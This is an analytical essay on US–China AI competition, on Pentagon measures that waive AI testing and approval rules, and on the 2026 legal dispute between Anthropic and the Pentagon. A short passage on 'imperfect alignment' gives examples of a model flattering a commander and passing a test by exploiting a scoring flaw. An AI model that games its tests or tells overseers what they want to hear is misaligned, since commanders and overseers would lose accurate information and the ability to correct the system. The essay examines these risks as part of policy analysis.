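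Those figures are shares of a budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth. But a small share limits how much AI can add to the budget's overall growth. If the rest of the budget grew by 5%, AI spending would have to rise about eightfold in one year, from 0.7% to 5.7% of the previous year's budget, for the whole budget to grow by 10%. An arms race also requires two participants, and the figures cover only the United States.

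The term "arms race" also fits AI poorly because AI is not a weapon. Scharre compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and most private investment in it has nothing to do with arms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* similarly attributes AI innovation to the profit motive and recommends judging success by revenue and market share. But commercial AI companies now supply the armed forces too. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight of them, including OpenAI and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks.

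In the interview with Rodriguez, Scharre calls the rivalry an "adoption competition" between organisational cultures. He argues that in most military revolutions, including those involving the tank and the aeroplane, working out how to use the technology has mattered more than having it first or having the best version. His economic example is the industrial revolution. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but rose by only 7% in Russia. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land surface.

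On Scharre's view, institutional brakes are still exposed to political pressure. He expects AI's more consequential advantages to come from civilian uses, because productivity gains compound. If so, a hospital or factory that is slow to adopt AI weakens the country in the long run, and a government worried about China has a reason to speed up adoption in both. A true arms race would give it less reason to care about hospitals. But the industrial example took sixty years, so it is a weak argument for rushing any particular system past its tests.

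### Why belief in a race may be enough

Scharre rejects the term, but he does not claim that the competition is safe. In a 2019 Foreign Affairs article, he argued that the real danger for each country was that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe AI, not that the country would fall behind.

The V-22 Osprey, a military aircraft whose rotors tilt to let it take off like a helicopter, shows how time pressure can undermine testing. Its developers planned 103 tests of vortex ring state, a condition in which a rotor loses lift because it descends into its own downwash, but under schedule pressure they carried out 33. In April 2000 an Osprey entered that state and crashed, killing 19 service members. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had been more important than doing all the testing they could. Because the deadline came from a budget rather than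 a rival, the case does not show how much foreign competition adds to such pressure.

A slow bureaucracy can still rush testing. The F-35 fighter took 25 years from initial conception to first operational deployment, yet the Pentagon began producing it before its first test flight. Scharre expects armed forces to do the same with AI, losing years to contracts and data problems and then hurrying through the testing that would have found the faults.

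Commanders' need for reliable weapons works against these pressures, and armed forces often build equipment to withstand harsher conditions than commercial products can. But they also tolerate more accidents than most employers. Scharre reports that more than 5,000 American service members died in accidents unrelated to war between 2006 and 2020, nearly 32% of all deaths in the force. A commander used to such numbers may accept a failure rate that would be unacceptable in a hospital.

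Speed in combat could also weaken human control. In 2016 Robert Work, then the deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if its competitors let machines make decisions that were faster but worse. Scharre compares the problem to automated trading, which has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets. Regulators can halt trading for everyone, but no authority can make two armies pause. He thinks a war too fast for people to control is decades away, and he describes a strong belief among US officers that humans should stay involved.

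How much a government fears losing the AI race depends on what it thinks the winner would gain. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AI with human-level abilities in every domain would not let one nuclear power disarm another. The attacker could not rehearse such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. A state with a huge lead in AI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

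If Fearon is right, "whoever wins SI wins" exaggerates what the winner would gain, and the United States and China have less reason to take risks than their leaders believe. But leaders act on their beliefs, and Brundage warns in the same collection that a state might even attack first if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

### Civilian rules under pressure

Fear of China can affect hospitals and courts only through the rules that govern them. In Washington, it has at least been used to justify changing those rules. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI. The Action Plan says that American companies must be free of red tape if the country is to maintain its global leadership in AI. It tells agencies to identify and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI, to review Federal Trade Commission investigations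 for theories of liability that unduly burden it, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding on AI-related funding. Regulation and liability are two of the brakes that the normal-technology view relies on.

Attempts to override state laws have met more resistance. The Action Plan itself says the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so they remain in force unless a court or Congress overrides them.

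Trump kept up the argument in September 2026, despite growing calls from people in technology and politics for stricter rules. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. In November he said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value.

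The remark about trillions of dollars is more about wealth than war. Graylin writes that the loudest believers in a decisive AI lead are the labs and their investors, who have a commercial interest in lighter regulation. Because commercial interests and fear of China both push toward deregulation, it is hard to tell how much of it would have happened without a rival. The same ambiguity applies to an executive order of June 2026, which set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Early drafts had proposed longer and stricter reviews. The Fudan analysis links the change to officials such as Sacks, who wanted to keep models improving quickly and feared that safety reviews would turn into a requirement for government approval.

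Rivalry has also produced new restrictions. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, under export controls that covered every location outside the United States and all foreigners inside it. The Fudan analysis cites a Reuters report that officials feared military or intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models. Anthropic shut off access worldwide and sent technical staff to discuss how to restore it. Few liability rules have stopped the spread of a product so abruptly. In November the department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. But export controls only restrict who can use an AI system, and do not check that it works safely for permitted users.

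Graylin rejects American labs' repeated claim that they cannot accept regulation because China will not slow down. He describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world and notes that the government reviews models before public release. This is a good answer to the claim that rivalry forces every government to deregulate. It is less relevant to war, because reviewing public chatbots may not restrain the PLA, and a government can approve a model for reasons other than safety.

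The European Union's AI Act applies to American companies that sell in the EU, and it lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models. Deregulation in Washington therefore does not free those companies from European rules. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so European governments can keep strict rules for civilian AI and still adopt military AI quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on this separation.

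### Attempts at mutual restraint

The first US–China agreement on military AI concerned nuclear weapons. In November 2024, after months of reported resistance, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use them, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024). The agreement covers only the final decision, so a leader could still rely on AI to judge whether an attack was under way.

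Scharre's interview describes how a human protected the world in 1983 by doubting a machine. A Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to pass the alarm on, but he judged it false because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides would meet by November. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical, though Washington writes "SI" where Beijing writes "AI". In the quoted passages, both governments promise to exchange views on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither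 mentions weapons.

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later the Commerce Department announced its new chip restrictions, and three days after that Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

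Bessent then announced that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI, but he worded the agreement in several ways. In one version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In another, no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. The second is much weaker, because a general who orders an offensive has been involved in launching it, even if drones then choose every target. Bessent also did not define "major."

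The Chinese account was even vaguer, with wording that could apply to chatbots as well as missiles. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi wanted the countries to prevent security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control". China's summary of the talks promised greater cooperation on AI, but the United States had not published its own summary as of 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety.

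Bessent insisted that a rule about human involvement had nothing to do with competition. That holds only while keeping a person involved causes little disadvantage on the battlefield. Once removing that person would make a machine fast enough to win, each side has a reason to break the rule, and neither can easily see whether the other has. In the 2025 collection, Vaynman and Volpe therefore suggest making military AI recognisable rather than trying to limit AI in general. Leading states and companies would form a kind of cartel with common standards, such as distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. Companies might join to win government contracts or to keep access to lucrative markets. Rivals would still have to agree to label the systems they most want to hide.

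Graylin is more hopeful. He objects to treating the rivalry as a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does. The two governments meet repeatedly and can observe much of each other's behaviour, so each can reward cooperation and punish cheating. He likens the commercial side of AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone. In that game, trust is enough to sustain cooperation. He treats national security as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where cooperation is harder to sustain because each side must detect cheating before it can punish it.

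A treaty among many states would face the same difficulty. Governments discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which works by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic because of the military incentives. He recommends steps a state can take without waiting for its rival to agree, such as paying for rigorous test facilities and being open about how it tests. These steps let a rival see that the government is spending money and time on making its software safe, even though the rival cannot inspect the software.

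## How the Pentagon waives its own testing and approval rules

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to set up a board that could waive the department's own rules when they held up the use of AI. The Pentagon wrote many of the rules it follows and can waive those, but only Congress can change a statute, and no single government can rewrite the law of war. Some civilian AI laws need no waiver because they have never covered armed forces.

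### Who made each rule

The EU AI Act's exemption for military systems also covers those used only for national security, even when a private company runs them. According to the Act's preamble, this is because national security is the member states' own responsibility and international law is a better framework for military AI. The exemption depends on how a system is used, so the Act applies to a military system that police take over, and a company that sells the same system to both soldiers and hospitals has to comply.

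American civilian agencies follow AI rules from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that OMB's December 2025 memorandum on language models does not apply to national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to follow it for those systems when practicable.

The Pentagon's non-statutory requirements include its directive on autonomous weapons, its guidance on responsible AI, and many of its rules on cybersecurity approval and testing.

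Statutes bind the Pentagon more firmly than its own rules do, but they cover fewer cases. Congress bars a major weapons programme from going beyond its first limited production run until initial operational testing is complete. That law does little to slow the purchase of a commercial chatbot subscription, which is not a major weapons programme.

On 30 September 2026 Hegseth ordered preparations for a new command for autonomous warfare, to be ready by October 2027. The president can create the command himself, but the budget and buying powers Hegseth described for it may require legislation, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Congress may well agree, since a Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with control over its own operational tests, though with narrower buying powers.

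Under the law of war, commanders must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. No waiver changes those duties, but the procedures for checking whether a weapon can comply with them are easier to change. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review the legality of new weapons, but the United States never ratified it and conducts its reviews under Pentagon policy.

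### The January 2026 strategy

The Trump administration has called the Pentagon the Department of War since 2025. In the Department of War's AI strategy (2026), a six-page memo dated 9 January, Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He tells the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The board can also refer other obstacles to more senior officials for immediate resolution.

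Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes data-sharing restrictions, cybersecurity approvals, test and evaluation, certification, contracting and hiring. He wants officials to weigh the risks of removing them "as if we were at war". In a speech at SpaceX's Texas headquarters that month, he said the department would now treat such barriers as operational risks, "not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to the Department of War's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

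The strategy's unclassified text sets no time limit on the board's waivers and does not require the board to record its reasons or publish its decisions. The Department of Homeland Security recently gave its chief AI officer a similar waiver power, which extends even to uses of AI that the department prohibits. But that officer has to consult relevant officials and document the technical and operational reasons for each exception, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

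Hegseth also directs the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange deliveries with vendors so that the department can deploy the latest frontier models within 30 days of their public release. He makes this a "primary procurement criterion", so a company that needs longer risks losing business.

Other parts of the strategy reward haste less directly. The AI office must measure how quickly projects deploy their software, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding for AI tools will depend largely on these figures. The strategy doesn't require the office to measure accidents or error rates, though a good measure of effects on missions might capture some of them. Seven showcase projects had to give their first demonstrations within six months. An office that refuses the AI office's request for data must justify the refusal within seven days, but the strategy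 adds no matching duty for an office that agrees, so officials who want to avoid trouble have a reason to agree.

### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth instructs officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". He never defines alignment, which AI researchers use to mean that a system pursues its users' goals. A misaligned model might tell a commander that his plan is sound because people tend to reward agreement, or it might pass a test by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Misalignment is different from an ordinary mistake, such as confusing a lorry with a rocket launcher in a blurred image, which software can make even when its goals match its users'.

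"Imperfect alignment" could also mean that some offices have not yet agreed to a plan. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth uses "aligned" to mean consistent, as when he requires existing AI guidance to align with the strategy. His speech also gives this reading some support. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) quotes him complaining about committee cycles that last months or years and then comparing the risks of slowness and imperfect alignment. The research meaning is still more likely, because the sentence appears in a passage about AI development and the term is common among the companies that build the models.

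If Hegseth does mean the research sense, his instruction applies to projects with very different risks. One of the seven showcase projects is developing AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Another gives chatbots to the department's three million civilian and military staff. A model that sometimes fails to follow its instructions may waste an office worker's time in the second project, but it could contribute to someone's death in the first. Hegseth treats speed as worth the risk in both, though it could be worth it in an office and not in a strike.

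### One model from release to military use

If a company releases a language model on 1 March, the armed forces should have it by 31 March under the 30-day target. The Pentagon does not seem to have published timings for any real model, but its rules show which checks it would have to shorten.

Contracting can cause the first delay. In a conventional purchase, officials write requirements, invite bids and negotiate terms before anyone installs the software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 makes two faster routes the default for software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. In the first, a commercial solutions opening, the department describes a problem and companies propose products. The second, other transaction authority, lets the department sign agreements outside most of the usual procurement regulations. A company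 can skip much of this process if its existing contract covers new versions. Hegseth also wants AI contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model, which can cause further delays if the company objects.

The model then needs an authority to operate, a senior official's formal acceptance of the security risk of running it on a particular network. A team documents how it will protect the system, assessors check the protections, and the official decides. Another part of the armed forces may then repeat much of the work for its own network. Hegseth calls for "rapid reciprocity", under which one office accepts another's approval.

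The clearest public figures on how much time this could save are for a different technology, counter-drone weapons. A Pentagon memo is meant to cut the time for approving tested and validated systems from months to days or weeks, according to the department's release in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. It also allows temporary or conditional approvals where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, and it shortens legal reviews to about ten days once reviewers have the information they need. If an official has not decided within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. The guidance itself may have been hurried, since Hegseth had to issue a "corrected copy" soon after unveiling it (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

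How a model is tested depends on its intended job. For a model that summarises intelligence reports, evaluators might compare its summaries with those of human analysts and check what it leaves out when reports conflict. Hegseth's strategy gives operators AI early and gathers their feedback "within days not years", so some of the learning happens during use. The September instruction applies this idea in a more orderly way, by having programmes plan their tests early and connect operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and update the software. This could make testing faster without making it less thorough.

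Reusing earlier approvals works better for hardware than for language models. Under the counter-drone memo, the armed services do not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use, unless a material change creates a new risk. A new version of a language model is nearly always a material change, because it may fail at tasks that the previous version handled well. An office can reuse another office's test results if it uses the same version for a similar job, but results for last year's model are much less useful. An evaluation that takes several months may finish after the model has been replaced, and the 30-day target makes this more likely.

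Some checks remain even for software that the Pentagon wants quickly. Under the September instruction, a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical or security-critical code, and AI-written code goes through the same checks as human-written code, or similar ones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that developers may not put non-public department information into a generative AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. In the example, a programmer therefore could not paste military code into the company's public chatbot on 1 March.

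The Pentagon has already moved quickly with commercial AI models. In December 2025 Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a website that offers staff a government version of Google's Gemini. A month later he said that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, would join it by the end of January. These dates do not show when the security work began or what tests the models went through.

### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

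On 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the push for speed a broader legal basis with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon. It replaces National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration issued in October 2024. Trump blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and left the government dependent on single vendors. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from prioritizing cautious governance to prioritizing fast adoption.

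NSPM-11's four pillars are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under adoption, agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Adaptation means using commercial or open-source AI where it suits the mission, and customising or building systems otherwise.

NSPM-11's assurance duties are more demanding than anything in Hegseth's strategy. Agencies must ensure that the AI they adopt is designed to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives, which is close to alignment in the research sense. Controllability is the ability to monitor and correct a system. The memorandum requires "rigorous" testing and gives the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard testing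 methods. It also calls for a plan for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

Trump's memorandum and Hegseth's strategy are compatible because neither specifies how steerable a system must be. An official can require a steerable design and still accept a model that sometimes misbehaves. Much will depend on the testing methods, since a vague standard would let the officials whom Hegseth judges on speed decide how steerable is enough.

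Assurance also means that agencies must make sure no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. This requirement has little to do with safety tests. It protects a unit from losing its software in the middle of a mission, but needing approval could also slow a company's attempt to fix or withdraw a faulty model.

NSPM-11's accountability duties forbid agencies to develop or use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties and privacy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does create duties, but the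 agencies that use the AI largely monitor their own compliance, and the memorandum gives outsiders no right to enforce it in court.

Trump also ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems that is as consistent with the civilian rules as appropriate. This may narrow the gap left by the exemptions from OMB's rules. OMB's director, a committee on national security systems and others will write the policy and decide how much consistency is appropriate.

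### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons. By mid-November, the Pentagon seems not to have publicly announced a new version. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without releasing it.

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The aim was to make failures that lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban autonomous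 weapons or require a person to approve every shot.

For some autonomous weapons, senior officials must review the system before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, so the Pentagon could bypass its best-known limit on autonomous weapons long before the Barrier Removal Board existed. The review may not have slowed anyone much. FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* reported that Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, confirmed shortly before the 2023 update that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review. The rule may have discouraged people from proposing such weapons, or nobody may have been ready to build one.

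The January 2023 version clarified the review process. The Arms Control Association thought the clarification was meant to make autonomous weapons easier to advance, because developers would know what they had to do to win approval. Clearer rules can therefore speed up a technology even when all the required tests remain in place.

NSPM-11 also requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. An annual review could remove obsolete rules, or add new ones when weapons fail in unexpected ways. It also gives opponents of a restriction a yearly chance to weaken it.

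Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He worried that a rapid update would put American troops and allies at risk, and he asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

Critics of the directive also disagree about what it should cover. Noah Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues for clearer definitions because people cannot agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon. For example, targeting software that ranks a thousand targets for officers to approve does not itself attack anything, so it falls outside the 2012 definition even if the officers approve nearly every suggestion.

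Some members of Congress want to close that gap. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If such provisions become law, the Barrier Removal Board could not waive them.

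### The Government Accountability Office's findings

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon's internal checks in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report dated 14 October 2026. The report covers "Responsible AI", the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Pentagon adopted this approach partly because it expected troops to use a system sooner if they trusted it. By February 2026 the department had reported 378 uses of AI.

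The office in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its implementation plan were incomplete in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials said they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation that had transferred the AI office to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for the Barrier Removal Board.

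A council meant to help the Defense Department's components solve problems with responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told GAO that more collaboration could have eased difficulties they had during that period. The council still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets and supporting tactical decisions. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent hundreds, but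 not knowing whether anyone will monitor a deployed targeting system would be a serious gap even in one project.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR in a report carried by KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction", although the department had signalled that people should follow it. Because the memo is only guidance, officials hardly need a waiver to neglect it.

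These findings are weak evidence about the effect of Hegseth's strategy, because many of the problems are older. The council stopped meeting before he took office. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that two founding policies for the AI office were still drafts in June 2024, which left its responsibilities unclear. The strategy calls for deploying much more AI in a department that already had few people checking it. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October.

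### The argument over the waivers

Hegseth argues that many of the barriers are left over from older technology and older kinds of war. The argument has some merit. When two offices run the same security checks on the same software, the second set may add little, and an approval process is a poor way to manage risk if the model is out of date by the time it is approved. Delay also puts people at risk, because a base is exposed to drones while it waits months for permission to use a tested counter-drone weapon.

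Hegseth's supporters can add that the board cannot override the law. The release on the counter-drone memo likewise says that the memo does not authorise violations of law or compromises to safety. In his January speech, Hegseth defined responsible AI as truthful AI that the department employs "securely and within the laws". That definition leaves out anything the law does not require, so an official could satisfy it without monitoring a system after deployment, unless another rule required monitoring.

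Waiving tests also weakens the law as a safeguard. A commander must take feasible precautions to avoid harming civilians, which requires knowing how often his software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. If the Pentagon waives the test that would have measured this, he still has the legal duty but has less of the information he needs to fulfil it. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI.

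The Pentagon does not seem to have published a list of the requirements the board has waived, which makes both sides' claims hard to check. The critics' fears are exaggerated if the board has mainly removed duplicate paperwork, but not if it has excused targeting software from realistic trials. NSPM-11 has a better model for exceptions in another context. It requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but lets agency heads grant exceptions of up to a year, which they must report in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

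The administration still requires some kinds of paperwork. In October 2026 the Pentagon sent its buyers templates for enforcing political neutrality in language models and told them that compliance was mandatory, The Vanguard USA reported. Vendors may have to supply extra documents before a sale, which could slow purchases, so the Pentagon evidently accepts some delay for goals it values.

Rivalry with China only partly explains the waivers. The Department of Homeland Security polices borders and airports rather than fighting foreign armies, yet it gave its AI chief a power much like the board's. The revised policy lists reducing administrative burden among its aims. A government that dislikes internal rules may waive them whether or not it has a rival, though fear of losing a war makes the waivers easier to defend.

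## What happens when AI companies set limits on military use

The Pentagon can't waive a condition that a supplier has put in a contract the way it can waive its own rules. Its dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is the best evidence of how long such a condition lasts once the Pentagon wants it removed.

### The contract and the two refused uses

The fullest public record is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out mostly undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

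Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial terms. The Pentagon could use Claude for offensive cyber operations and to analyze foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions were purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

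In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot website. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth's AI strategy made "any lawful use" a standard term for the department's AI contracts.

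Under such a clause, the law is the only limit on what the customer does with the model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that this was too weak for surveillance because lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible. He objected to autonomous weapons on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough for them and a mistake could be grave. The Pentagon writes its own directive on such weapons, so the clause leaves much of the decision about using Claude in them to the Pentagon.

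The Pentagon mainly argued that AI companies should not decide how the military uses their technology. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable", but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

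This argument also has a practical version. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. An officer facing incoming drones can't wait for a supplier to answer. But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

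### From ultimatum to designation

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created in 2010 to protect military systems from sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

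Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing up to six months for those that depended on it. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

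The dispute over military terms quickly spread to civilian agencies. According to Lin's order, the Treasury, the housing finance regulator and the Department of Health and Human Services were among those that moved to drop Claude. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about being associated with it. Under the argument from military competition, pressure from the armed forces should speed up civilian adoption, but here it briefly discouraged it, at least for one company's product.

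### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws. In California, Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled most of them unlawful on 27 August. The law in her case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that they had not given it a chance to respond beforehand.

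The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, which declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. The judges weighed the financial harm to one company against interfering with how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was by then at war with Iran. The war therefore made judges more reluctant to intervene, which weakened an institutional brake that no waiver board can remove.

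On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law at issue covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The majority reasoned that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain military operations even if the company does nothing to a model after delivery. It also held that the Pentagon's failure to follow the required procedures before the designation did not affect the outcome.

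The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", but under this law only the company's actions mattered, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

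The judges in the majority and Anthropic both started from the premise that AI is unpredictable. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had given much the same reason for not allowing Claude to be used in autonomous weapons. The worry is reasonable, but it applies equally to the models that would replace Claude, so it is a better argument for testing models than for changing supplier.

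For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but Lin's injunction blocks the wider measures. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and on 18 November the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The D.C. Circuit had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

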